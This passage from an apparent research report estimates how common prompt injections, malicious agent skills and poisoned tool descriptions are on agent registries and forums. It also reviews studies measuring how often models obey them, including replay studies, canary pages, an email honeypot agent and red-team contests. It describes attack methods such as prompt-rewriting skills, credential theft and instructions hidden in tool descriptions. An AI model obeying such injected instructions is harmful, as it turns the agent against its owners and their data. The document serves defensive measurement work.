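| Koi Security | 2,857 | Company audit | 341 (11.9%) |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | Manual review of 620 flagged skills | 400 (0.27%) |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | Running the skills and manual review, from 2,473 candidates | 627 (0.95%) |

The ClawHavoc campaign explains most of the difference. Without its 335 skills, Koi Security's rate would be six in 2,522, or 0.24%, close to the rate in *MalSkills*. The campaign spread programs that steal passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets from Macs and Windows computers. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that researchers had linked at least 1,184 skills to it by 5 February. These skills came from only 12 accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. An attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

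*SkillGate* (2026) puts those 1,184 skills at roughly 20% of all listed skills. That implies a registry of about 5,900 skills, twice as many as Koi Security had audited a few days earlier. If the 1,184 includes skills the registry had already removed, it shouldn't be divided by a count of current listings. The registry also grew so fast that even if all 1,184 had stayed online, they would have been only 1.8% of the skills on ClawHub in April.

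Removal affects the April figure as well. *From Instructions to Exploits* reports a second check of the registry on 15 July, when only 23 of its 627 malicious skills were still identifiable there. Two publishers had accounted for a large part of the 627, and all of their malicious skills were gone. A survey that started in July would have missed almost all of the 627, although anyone who had already installed one could still have it.

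Both of the larger surveys give lower bounds, since people reviewed only flagged skills. Unreviewed scan results would also be misleading, as *MalSkills* confirmed 65% of its flagged skills and *From Instructions to Exploits* confirmed 25% of its candidates. Scanners often disagree too. In *After the Party* (2026), three security scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 ClawHub skills that all three had checked.

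Registries that scan skills before listing them still let some malicious ones through. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries with security checks. The survey can't show what share of malicious skills the checks blocked, because blocked skills never appeared in it.

### Malware, injected text and careless code

*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that most were ordinary supply-chain abuse, in which an attacker publishes a harmful package where people download software. A few large campaigns produced most of the 703 skills. Many of the aims, such as stealing passwords or running commands remotely, are also seen in malicious packages on conventional software registries.

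Some skills did attack the agent through its instructions. Two of them, moltbookagent and publish-dist, describe the agent as an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent" and include a script that rewrites its prompt. These skills attack through both code and instructions, because the script changes the text the agent will later obey. Skills in ClawHavoc also did both, installing malware and directing agents to find and send credentials. Skills with injected text are only some of the malicious skills, so the April survey could have confirmed injected text in at most 0.95% of skills.

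Much higher percentages usually refer to vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. *SkillSieve* cites two such studies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported critical issues in 13.4% of skills, and a team including Liu reported vulnerabilities in 26.1% of a different collection. A skill that handles a password carelessly can be vulnerable even if its author meant no harm, so adding these figures to a count of malicious skills would mix mistakes with deliberate attacks.

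### Tool servers

The same distinction matters for tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Tool poisoning, the attack most like prompt injection, hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) looked for tool poisoning in the protocol's official registry. The registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, and Kraishan could download and scan source code for 14,353 of them.

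The scan found no tool poisoning, and Kraishan calculates an upper bound of 0.027% on its prevalence by counting all 14,353 servers as checked. But the scanner looks for poisoning in tool descriptions, which it recovered from only 4,238 code repositories. The same formula gives an upper bound of about 0.09% with 4,238 as the denominator.

Even that bound applies only to poisoning that the scanner could detect. The scanner used four patterns for poisoning, and an attacker could avoid them by wording the instruction differently. Kraishan measured the scanner's precision on each of the other kinds of problem by labelling 42 flagged examples, but could not do this for poisoning because the scanner flagged no examples of it.

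An earlier survey of several registries, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), found six suspicious tool descriptions in the registry mcp.so. Four were demonstrations of the attack, and the other two could cause a model to confuse one tool with another. One description included an instruction that, after finishing its current task, the model should call a tool that marks an email as handled.

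A developer can also change a tool's description after a survey. The official registry doesn't record such changes because it doesn't store tool descriptions. Kraishan compared the information it does store across versions of 8,900 servers that had more than one version. Of these, 370 (4.2%) had moved their online address to a different host while keeping the same name. Most of the moves were probably routine, but someone who took over a server could make the same change, and the protocol wouldn't alert the server's users.

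Vulnerable servers are much more common. Kraishan's scanner flagged serious weaknesses in 11.1% of servers, and correcting for false alarms lowered the figure to about 7.6%. The most common problem was that servers accepted connections without checking who was making them. For some other problems, most flags were wrong. For example, only seven of the 42 flagged examples of command injection, which lets an outsider run commands on the server, were real.

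The published rates for vulnerable servers also depend on which servers the researchers counted:

- Hasan and colleagues, whose results Kraishan cites, found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers.
- *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* identified 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 registry entries, or 1.2%.
- Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 servers on the public internet and found 68 vulnerabilities. One server can have several, so this doesn't mean that 16% of the servers were vulnerable.

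*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of the projects it examined in six marketplaces as low-value or abandoned. If only half of the 67,057 registry entries had working servers, including all 833 vulnerable ones, the vulnerable servers would make up 2.5% of working servers rather than 1.2% of all entries. In Padilla's measurements, 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days.

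### What a single agent might meet

Rates per page, post and skill are hard to compare because an agent may read thousands of pages but install only a few skills. At a rate of eight injected pages per million, an agent that reads 1,000 random web pages has about a 0.8% chance of opening at least one with an injection. An agent that reads 40 random Moltbook posts in one visit has about a 13% chance of reading at least one injection, if every post flagged in the Observatory archive is a real injection. An owner who installed ten random skills from ClawHub in April 2026 had about a 9% chance of installing at least one malicious skill.

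The consequences also differ, because an agent is more likely to obey a skill than a post, and a skill's scripts may run with the agent's full permissions.

Owners don't choose skills at random either. *After the Party* found that the top 10% of skills received 47% of all downloads, so the risk depends mainly on whether those skills include malicious ones. ClawHavoc's operators inflated their skills' download counts and ratings to make them appear above legitimate skills, so an owner who chose from the top of the list in early February could have faced a higher risk than one who chose at random.

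## How often do agents obey the instructions they find?

Agents run on their owners' machines, where outsiders can't see whether they obey an injection, so researchers have measured compliance indirectly. They replay real injections to models, plant harmless instructions (canaries) on live sites, or read agents' public replies. Developers could also use telemetry, the logs of what their own models read and do.

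| Method | Is the number of exposures known? | Does it show that an agent acted? | Are they real users' agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Yes | Only if the model has tools | No |
| Canaries | Rarely | Yes, if the response can't come from an ordinary crawler or a person | Yes |
| Public replies | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Developers' telemetry | Yes, for the injections that the developer detects | Yes | Yes, but only for one developer's models |

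### Replaying real injections

Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 differently worded injections from those they had found on the web and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats: plain text, HTML, the server's raw response with its headers, and a snapshot of the page's structure as a browser displays it. The researchers read all 5,200 results to see whether the model had followed the injection.

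| Format | Runs that obeyed | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Most failures happened because the page was too long for the model. A model that produces no answer can't obey an injection, but the run still counts towards the total, so failures make the raw format look safer than it is. Simply leaving them out changes little, because the percentages imply that two raw runs obeyed, which rounds to 0.2% of either the full 1,300 or the 965 that finished.

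The larger problem is that small models had the most trouble with long pages and were also the most obedient, obeying 8.0% of the time on plain text compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. If all the failed raw runs had finished and obeyed 8.0% of the time, the rate for raw responses would have been about 2.2%. That is still below the rate for plain text, so the format probably matters too. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that HTML shows when an instruction is in a hidden part of the page, while plain text makes it look like ordinary content.

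The plain-text rate may be too low. Converting a page to text normally discards its headers and code comments, so any of the 100 injections placed there would not have reached the models in that format.

Closed-source models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs and obeyed it in 0.6%. In six runs across the whole study, a model identified the injection and still obeyed it, for example by switching to German.

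These rates are not the chance that an agent obeys a random injected page, because the sample gave every wording equal weight, although some are far more common than others. All 81 obedient runs came from the same 100 injections, so a few effective injections could account for most of them. The models had no tools, so the study can't show whether a model that returned random numbers on request would also have sent someone a file.

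### A link on Moltbook

Before testing live agents, Zenity Labs ran a private trial in which agents using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus read a copy of Moltbook's newest posts with one of Zenity's own posts added. The agents mostly ignored simple prompt injections, and they skipped or downvoted posts that pushed hard for engagement. They responded better to posts that told a story or asked an open question.

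The company then published posts on Moltbook about a supposed project to help agents coordinate. The posts linked to a web page that logged its visitors. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. Zenity Labs concluded that it had manipulated over 1,000 agents.

The number of addresses may differ from the number of agents, however, because several agents on one company's network can share an address, and a home connection's address can change during the week. Crawlers or people watching Moltbook could also have followed the link. Zenity Labs reports over 1,000 agents in its results but "hundreds" in its conclusion.

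No one outside Moltbook knows how many agents read the posts. The 1,600 visits would be a 16% response rate if agents read the posts 10,000 times, but 0.16% if they read them a million times. Other agents also published their own variations of the posts, and some of the visits may have come from those.

It is also unclear whether opening the link counts as obeying an injection. An agent might have opened it to learn more about the project, as a person reading a forum might. Under this report's working definition, a link that a reader can consider and ignore is an offer rather than an injection. The private trial supports this interpretation, since agents mostly ignored the posts that most resembled injections.

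The experiment is still good evidence that a stranger's post can bring agents to a page the stranger controls. That page could contain an injection, so visiting it exposes the agents to a new risk. The experiment didn't test what the agents would have done if they had found one there.

To separate obedience from interest, researchers could publish pairs of similar posts with the same kind of link, and randomly choose one post in each pair to also instruct agents to open the link. If the plain posts drew 30 visits each and the others 36, the instruction would have raised visits by 20%. Researchers wouldn't need to know how many agents read the posts, as long as both versions reached similar audiences.

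### Hidden text on a website

*Prompt Injection Experiment* (Monperrus, 2026) used a stricter test. For 11 days in April, pages on Monperrus's website contained one of three invisible instructions, chosen at random. Each told agents to request a certain address and include a code and the agent's name. A crawler that only collects links could copy the code, but it wouldn't fill in its name.

The site logged 48 outside requests. Eleven contained a code, although one results table lists only ten. None contained both a code and a name. Seven of the 11 came from visitors identifying themselves as the crawlers of OpenAI and the Chinese search company Baidu. The other four seem to have come from one or more visitors using Firefox.

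Monperrus reports that OpenAI's crawler "executed" all three instructions. But it left the name blank or sent the placeholder from the instruction unchanged, as a program that copies addresses out of a page would. Another crawler, Bytespider, made requests that included stray punctuation from the surrounding code. Monperrus classed those as mechanical copying, an explanation that also fits OpenAI's crawler.

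One request from Baidu's crawler included the name "claude" but no code. Monperrus suggests that the crawler may run on Anthropic's model, but a single request is very weak evidence. The experiment therefore found no confirmed compliance, but the compliance rate can't be calculated because the number of agents that read the hidden text is unknown and could be zero.

### What agents write in reply

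*Agents in the Wild* examined replies to Moltbook posts that it had classed as attacks. It labelled 4.9% of the replies compliant and 7.5% defensive, a category that included warnings to other agents. Another 17.0% discussed the post as a philosophical question. Prompt injection was only a small part of what the study counted as attacks, so the 4.9% is not a compliance rate for prompt injection.

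A compliant reply is also weak evidence that the agent did anything. A language model can write "done, I've upvoted it" without calling any tool, because that is a plausible next comment in a thread. An agent that obeys may not reply, and an attacker who wants a password would prefer that it didn't. Agents that read the post and ignored it don't appear among the replies either, so the share of readers that obeyed could be far above or below 4.9%.

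Replies are much better evidence when the injection asks for a reply. If an agent answers the houseplant post with "haddock", the comment is the requested action. A researcher would still have to rule out that a person typed it. To calculate a rate, they would also need to know how many agents had read the post.

### Developers' logs and decoy agents

A company that hosts a model could use its own logs to count how often agents encounter injected instructions and how often they obey them. It would first have to detect the injections, which would introduce labelling errors, and its agreements with customers may prevent it from keeping the text. It also has a commercial reason to publish only flattering figures.

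Developers usually publish results from their own tests, in reports called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one section on prompt injection and another on unintended engagement with messages from external agents, so the company already examines agent-to-agent contact as a separate problem. A rate from live traffic would be more useful than test results for estimating how many agents strangers hijack.

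Independent researchers could get similar data from a honeypot, a decoy that exists to attract attacks. They would expose their own agent to other people's instructions, rather than planting an instruction for other people's agents to find, as they would with a canary. The decoy agent could hold false passwords and read Moltbook on the usual schedule while software recorded every post it read and every tool it called. The software should also intercept the decoy's posts and payments, because a hijacked decoy could otherwise attack others.

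Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 exposures leads to compliance takes about 3,000 exposures with no compliance. In the experiment described earlier, the researchers' own agents on Moltbook each made about 400 visits in a week. At 40 posts per visit, and with injections in 0.35% of posts, each agent would read about 56 injections, so reaching 3,000 would take 54 agents running for a week. Repeated readings of the same posts would raise the number of agents needed.

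### Six thousand emails and no leak

The best-known honeypot of this kind is an OpenClaw agent called Fiu. Irarrázaval gave it an email address and a file of secrets, then invited Hacker News readers to make it leak the file (*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, 2026). Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with about 15 lines of instructions that told it not to reveal the file or run commands from emails. In three days, it received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that the total later reached 6,000 attempts and that the secrets never leaked.

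The 6,000 failed attempts were not independent. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu started skipping emails as probable injections, and around the 500th it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. If the attempts had been independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 0.05%. Counting each of the 2,000 people as one attempt raises the bound to 0.15%, but that still doesn't account for Fiu's increasing tendency to treat emails as attacks.

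An ordinary agent wouldn't see that many attacks and grow suspicious, and its owner may not have written rules against obeying emails. The attackers also had little chance to learn from Fiu's replies, since most attacks were single emails. Willison thinks the result is consistent with a real improvement in leading models, but still advises against using them where an injection could do irreversible damage.

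### How well do leading models resist?

Contests in simulated settings give attackers more information. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from late 2025. Participants had to make an agent take a specific harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read, and usually also keep its final answer from revealing the attack. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

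Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, because the attackers could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But the rates also understate how often agents complied, because an attack that worked but left a trace in the answer usually counted as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its published rate. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the attacks that produced the action also passed the test for concealment, so its compliance rate was probably about 2%, not the published 0.5%.

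The choice of attacks affects the results just as much. The contest's organiser, the security company Gray Swan, later selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against every model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes Gray Swan's separate benchmark of strong attacks. The same model gets very different results on the original contest attacks, the selected attacks and the benchmark.

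| Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All contest attempts | 0.5% |
| Contest attacks that had already beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| One attempt from the benchmark of strong attacks | 4.7% |

Newer models resist injected instructions better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers who had 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. The rate was 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5, two other Anthropic models. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external test of indirect injection.

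The 2.0% is the share of cases in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. The average success rate of a single attempt was therefore between 0.13%, if only one attempt succeeded in each of those cases, and 2.0%, if all 15 did.

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 tests of agents that use a web browser. Even if those tests were a random sample, up to about 2.3% of similar situations could still be vulnerable. The result is consistent with a large improvement but doesn't show that browser agents are immune.

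OpenAI's 7 October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also covers prompt injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness to direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 2.0%, because the companies used different attacks and probably allowed different numbers of attempts.

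How often an agent obeys injected instructions can depend more on its setting than on its model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Fiu, resisted all attacks in a restricted coding environment, even when attackers had 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

Compliance rates for leading models may also be a poor guide to Moltbook, where some agents could be running much weaker models. Suppose 90% of exposures involve a model that obeys 0.1% of injections, and 10% involve a small model that obeys 4%. The average compliance rate is then 0.49%, and the small model accounts for about four fifths of the hijackings. A survey of which models agents use would therefore improve the estimate more than another precise test of the best model.

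### From one reading to thousands

Even a low compliance rate can become a large risk if an agent reads many injections. If the agent obeys each one with probability *p*, it resists one with probability 1 − *p* and resists *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that it obeys at least once is therefore:

risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent that fetches 40 Moltbook posts every half hour reads 1,920 posts a day. If 0.35% of them contain injections, it will read about 200 injections a month and 2,400 a year.

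| Chance of obeying one injection | Risk after 10 | Risk after 200 | Risk after 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 91% |
| 1% | 10% | 87% | Almost 100% |

Real readings don't fit the formula's assumption that they are independent and all have the same chance of success. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models and reran them on the same models. At least half worked again, although only 0.5% to 1.3% of all attempts on the Claude models had succeeded. Success seems to depend mostly on the particular attack and situation, and less on chance at each reading.

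This makes rereading one post much less dangerous than the formula implies. If a post stays on Moltbook's "hot" list for 17 days, as some have, an agent could read it over 800 times. If *p* is 0.1%, the formula gives a risk of about 56%. But suppose that one injection in 1,000 always works on this agent and the others never do. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but reading a single injection 800 times now carries a risk of only 0.1%. Reading 800 different ones would bring the risk back to about 56%.

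Tests with repeated attempts show the same effect. According to The Decoder, one strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%. For Opus 4.6 on a graphical screen, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1% with safeguards and 78.6% without them, and independent attempts without safeguards would have given almost 100%. Nearly every attack seems to fail in some situations. These rates can't be applied directly to a forum, because an attacker in a test may change tactics after each failure, while a post usually stays the same.

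Dependence also changes how hijackings are spread across agents. Suppose 10,000 agents running the same model read one post, and the average compliance rate is 0.1%. The expected number of hijackings is ten, whether or not the agents respond independently. If they do, the actual number will usually be close to ten. If they all respond alike, the post has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hijacking all 10,000 agents and otherwise hijacks none, so a month without hijackings is only weak evidence that the next month will be safe.

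### Testing other people's agents

Live experiments use agents whose owners haven't agreed to take part. Zenity Labs chose a harmless link, but the company also recorded visitors' IP addresses, which can count as personal data under European law, and published a map of their locations. Reading test posts also costs owners money. Irrarázaval's agent used about $200 of model credits on 4,000 emails, or five cents each. Five cents is a small cost for one owner, but other agents republished variations of Zenity Labs' posts, and the company couldn't stop those copies from spreading.

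Third parties can also be affected. Google suspended Irarrázaval's account because the large number of emails and the agent's activity looked like fraud. Monperrus's experiment ended early when someone reported the hidden text to the website's host as a policy violation, even though obeying it would only have added a line to a log.

Some researchers tell their subjects what happened. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes a test skill that a researcher named O'Reilly published in the registry now called ClawHub. When someone used it, a message appeared saying they had been hacked, "harmlessly". The owners learned about the danger, but only after running a stranger's code. O'Reilly also added 4,000 false downloads to the skill's count, which misled people comparing skills in the registry, including those who never installed it.

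Researchers could avoid much of this by asking for consent first. Companies already send fake phishing emails to their own staff, and researchers could similarly recruit owners who agree that their agents will meet a harmless injection at some point in the next few months. If the owners shared their agents' logs, the researchers could count the agents that read the injection, see what each one did, and calculate a compliance rate. That rate might be too low, because volunteers are probably more careful than other owners.

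In the injection, researchers should request an action that uses almost no resources and can't be mistaken for ordinary browsing, such as sending a random code to their server. They should delete the posts when the test ends and keep IP addresses only as long as they need them to count responses. They could also put an end date in the instruction, so that an agent that finds a copy months later has a reason to ignore it.

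## Which platform features change the rate, and how could that be shown?

Only one published study compares injection rates across several agent networks, and its data can't show what causes the differences. Experiments and changes a platform makes to its own rules could provide better evidence. Researchers who compare web-hosting companies have already worked through many of the same statistical problems.

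### Keane's comparison

Keane ran one keyword scanner over Moltbook, Clawk and 4claw and concluded that a platform's architecture is the main cause of its injection rate. The paper counts two collections from Moltbook separately, so it refers to four platforms although there are only three.

| Collection | Items | Published rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clawk | About 10,000 | 0.5% | None published |
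| 4claw | About 5,000 | 2.51% | None published |
| Moltbook, enlarged | 137,014 | 10.07% | 1.48%, from a scan of 207,391 items |
| Moltbook, first | 47,735 | 18.85% | 8.8% by the paper's own counts, with the faulty scanner |

Keane credits Clawk's low rate to structured tool calls and clear boundaries between messages, and estimates that such a design reduces the opportunity for injection about twentyfold. This estimate is just 10.07% divided by 0.5%, and the scanner that produced both figures also matched keywords inside harmless words.

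If the fault affected only Moltbook, its corrected rate would be three times Clawk's and lower than 4claw's. If the fault inflated all three rates by the same factor, the corrected rates would be about 0.08% for Clawk, 0.4% for 4claw and 1.5% for Moltbook, and the twentyfold difference would remain. So even the order of the platforms depends on corrections that Keane hasn't published.

*The Substring Trap* displays 13,528 items in three groups: 10,176 false positives, the real keyword matches from the main collection, and items from Clawk. The main collection's rate of 1.48% implies about 3,070 real matches, which leaves about 280 items from Clawk. The page doesn't give the number of Clawk items scanned. If it was still about 10,000 and all 280 are matches, Clawk's rate would be 2.8%, almost twice Moltbook's. For the rate to be 0.5%, Keane would have had to scan about 56,000 items.

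Post length could also create a difference, because a keyword scanner is more likely to make an accidental match in a longer text. If it wrongly matches 0.07% of words, it would flag about 10% of harmless 150-word posts but only 3% of harmless 45-word posts, and 45 words is roughly the most that fit in a Clawk post.

The sites have different rules too. 4claw describes itself as a moderated imageboard, bans instructions for hacking, discourages self-promotion and automatically purges old threads. Keane's categories of injection include embedded marketing, which made up 16.7% of the injections in the first Moltbook collection. A rule against self-promotion could lower 4claw's rate without stopping any attempt to hijack an agent. The purges also remove posts before a crawler can collect them.

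A few accounts could also change the ranking. Clawk's 0.5% rate came from about 50 flagged items, so one spammer adding 150 more would have quadrupled it.

Clawk also doesn't fit the description of its architecture, because it is much closer to Moltbook than to a system of structured messages. Clawk (2026) publishes instructions for agents that describe it as a "Twitter for AI Agents" with free-text posts of up to 280 characters. Agents register with one API call and fetch a fresh skill file and heartbeat file at the start of each session. Clawk also gives them the goal of growing their following and maximising engagement.

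The remaining evidence is that a faulty scanner flagged a smaller share of a small sample from Clawk than of a large sample from Moltbook. Even perfectly accurate rates for three platforms couldn't show which feature caused the difference, since any feature that Moltbook has and Clawk lacks would explain it equally well.

### Nine features that could matter

A feature can change the number of attempts, the number of times agents read them, or the chance that an agent obeys.

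| Feature | Mainly affects | Evidence from live platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an account | Attempts | Zenity Labs used extra accounts to get round posting limits |
| Posting limits | Attempts | New Moltbook agents did less after a limit, but different agents were joining |
| Duplicate detection | Attempts | Moltbook suspended a Zenity Labs account, which then led the company to vary its posts |
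| Proof of being an agent | Attempts and exposure | Many posts stayed unverified |
| Feed ranking | Exposure | Some posts stayed on the "hot" list for weeks |
| Automatic reading | Exposure | Agents fetch posts on a timer |
| Free text or structured messages | Attempts and compliance | No comparison of platforms |
| Moderation | Attempts and exposure | No measured effect on injections |
| Money on the platform | Attempts and harm | Many token posts and public wallet addresses |

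A posting limit on each account does little if accounts are easy to create. Zenity Labs found that a new Moltbook agent could post once every two hours, and an agent more than a day old could post once every 30 minutes. The company opened several accounts, waited until they were more than a day old, and controlled them all from one OpenClaw installation.

The injection campaign of 31 January shows how the two features work together. It published 1,884 posts in about three and a half hours. With an enforced limit of one post every 30 minutes, each account could have published only eight, so the attacker would have needed 236 accounts, or 942 under the limit for new accounts.

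Suspending accounts quickly has a similar effect to raising their price. Suppose each malicious post earns an attacker five cents on average, and an account publishes ten before the site suspends it. The attack then pays only if an account costs less than 50 cents. If the site suspends accounts after two posts, an account must cost less than ten cents.

Moltbook requires an email address and an X account for each agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99% of the X accounts linked to agents controlled only one, and concluded that the site had no bot farms. But 71.1% of those X accounts had a default picture and no biography, and a bot farm would look the same if its operator made a new X account for every agent. In *Clawstr*, its announcement of a rival network, Soapbox lists the sign-up requirement among Moltbook's faults and promises a network that needs no permission to join. Attackers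 could move there to avoid Moltbook's checks.

When Zenity Labs reused a post, Moltbook suspended its account for 24 hours, then for a week after further repeats. Zenity responded by generating posts with different personas, structures and tones. Duplicate detection can therefore reduce the number of copies while making the remaining injections harder for researchers to find with a keyword list.

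A test meant to admit only agents might stop people posting by hand, but an attacker can use a language model to pass it. 10a Labs notes that someone can get past Moltbook's test manually or with a model. Such a test may still make it harder to post thousands of times a minute.

**Feeds and automatic reading.** An agent that checks the newest posts every 30 minutes has a 1 in 30 chance of seeing a post that stays on the list for one minute, and a 1 in 3 chance if it stays for ten. With Moltbook's original four-hour interval, those chances would be 1 in 240 and 1 in 24. For a given time on the list, the change to 30 minutes therefore increased an average post's exposure eightfold, although that time would shrink if all the agents posted faster.

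The "hot" list is harder to enter. Zenity Labs estimated that a new post needed about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to reach the top ten. Once there, the post could reach agents at every visit. Votes also did little to remove bad posts, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had any downvotes.

Automatic reading also adds exposures. A site that waited for owners to ask for posts would have fewer, even with exactly the same posts.

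A structured platform might let agents exchange only an item number, a price and a delivery date. An attacker can't write "send me your password" in a field that accepts only a number. But most useful formats also need a description or a comment, which can hold an injection. A 280-character limit excludes long fake system messages, but still allows short instructions such as "reply with the name of a fish", which takes up 29 characters. In laboratory tests, page format affected how often models followed injected instructions, but those tests didn't compare message formats on forums.

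Moderation can stop repeat attempts by suspending accounts, or reduce exposure by deleting posts. A study of its effect needs to record posts before moderators remove them.

Money gives attackers a reason to post and gives a hijacked agent more to lose. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 Ethereum addresses in Moltbook's posts and comments and confirmed transaction histories for 3,529 of them. An attacker can look up the balances of such addresses and use them to choose targets. Nobody has compared injection rates on otherwise similar platforms with and without payments.

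### What hosting companies can teach

Hosting companies rent out the servers that websites run on, and some have far more phishing sites than others. The Dutch police asked which providers in the Netherlands were the worst, and *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) describes an attempt to answer them.

Large companies usually have the highest counts, so researchers divide by size, but the resulting rate depends on how they measure size. Dividing by all the internet addresses a company routes makes the rates for large companies too low, because many of those addresses host no websites. Dividing by the number of domain names makes the rates for free-hosting services too high, because their customers often share a domain name. On Moltbook, dividing by the 1.5 million registered agents instead of the 175,886 that posted would make the rate about 8.5 times lower.

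The lists of reported abuse have gaps as well. The study combined eight lists, and 93% of the pairs of domain names and internet addresses appeared on only one of them. A provider can therefore look worse just because someone is monitoring it. A list of reported agent injections would have the same bias, since far more researchers study Moltbook than 4claw.

The study also measures the amount of abuse separately from how long it lasts. Some abuse is unavoidable for a large company, but how long it stays online depends more on the company's response. For a forum, the equivalent measures would be the number of injections per 1,000 posts and the hours moderators typically take to remove one.

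Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues (2017), in *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?*, modelled phishing at 45,358 hosting companies to see how much of the variation came from size and type of business. Their model has this form:

ln(expected phishing domains) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a property of the company, such as the logarithm of its number of websites, and each *β* is the estimated effect of that property with the others held constant. The number of internet addresses assigned to a company explained 22% of the variation by itself. Adding the number of addresses that hosted websites, the number of domain names and the share of domains on shared servers raised this to 84%.

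In the model that used only assigned addresses, a company ten times larger had only 3.3 times as much phishing. Dividing phishing counts by company size assumes ten times as much. If a company with 1,000 addresses has ten phishing sites, this model predicts 33 for a company with 10,000. The larger company's rate per address would then be a third of the smaller one's, even if both took equal care.

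To study properties that are hard to collect, such as price, the researchers compared each of 105 companies with its "statistical twin", the company most similar to it in size and type. Companies with more WordPress sites had more phishing, and companies that charged more had less. The effect of price appeared only after the researchers accounted for differences between countries. Because of missing data, the full model used 82 observations, so its results are less certain than those for all 45,358 companies. A second list of phishing sites gave similar results.

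The paper attributes most variation in phishing to the structure of the market rather than to a few negligent companies. But other factors could still have important effects. The largest companies are millions of times bigger than the smallest, so size would explain most of the variation even if good security reliably halved abuse.

Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017), in *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, show how large the effect of security can be. They studied 1,259 companies that host many customers' sites on the same servers. They scanned 442,684 domains for 15 signs of security, such as up-to-date software, and grouped the signs statistically into four factors. After accounting for company size, these factors explained only another 10% of the variation in malware and 19% in phishing. But moving from the worst tenth of companies to the best on application security meant a quarter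 as many phishing incidents.

The researchers also estimated how much hosting companies influenced each factor. A site's hosting company explained 27% of the variation in server security and 20% in application security, but less than 8% in the two factors that depended more on customers. Companies could influence the first two through updates and default settings. A forum study could similarly separate the effects of what the operator controls, such as posting limits, from the effects of who chooses to join.

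One of their examples shows why this separation matters. Companies with more outdated content-management systems (software for editing websites) had more phishing, which made outdated software look like the cause. But when the researchers controlled for the total number of sites using any content-management system, having more outdated ones was associated with less phishing. The apparent danger came from having complex sites at all. In a comparison of forums, free-text posts could similarly look like the cause of injections that occur because a forum attracts cryptocurrency traders.

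The paper also warns against applying a result for companies to individual websites. For example, forums that allow links may have more injections even though the injections are in posts without links. A study would have to examine individual posts as well as forum totals.

Even companies that offer the same service can differ in important ways. In *Apples, oranges and hosting providers*, Tajalizadehkhoob, Korczyński and colleagues (2016) grouped 45,434 hosting providers by business profile and found significant differences between the groups in how long phishing sites stayed online. There are too few agent networks for a similar analysis, so comparing a forum for traders with one for programmers might be misleading.

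### Moltbook's rule changes

When a platform changes a rule, researchers can compare the platform before and after, which avoids many of the differences between platforms. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied six changes to Moltbook's instruction files, usually by comparing the seven days before each change with the seven days after. They measured posts, comments and spam, not injections, and used no other platform or community as a control.

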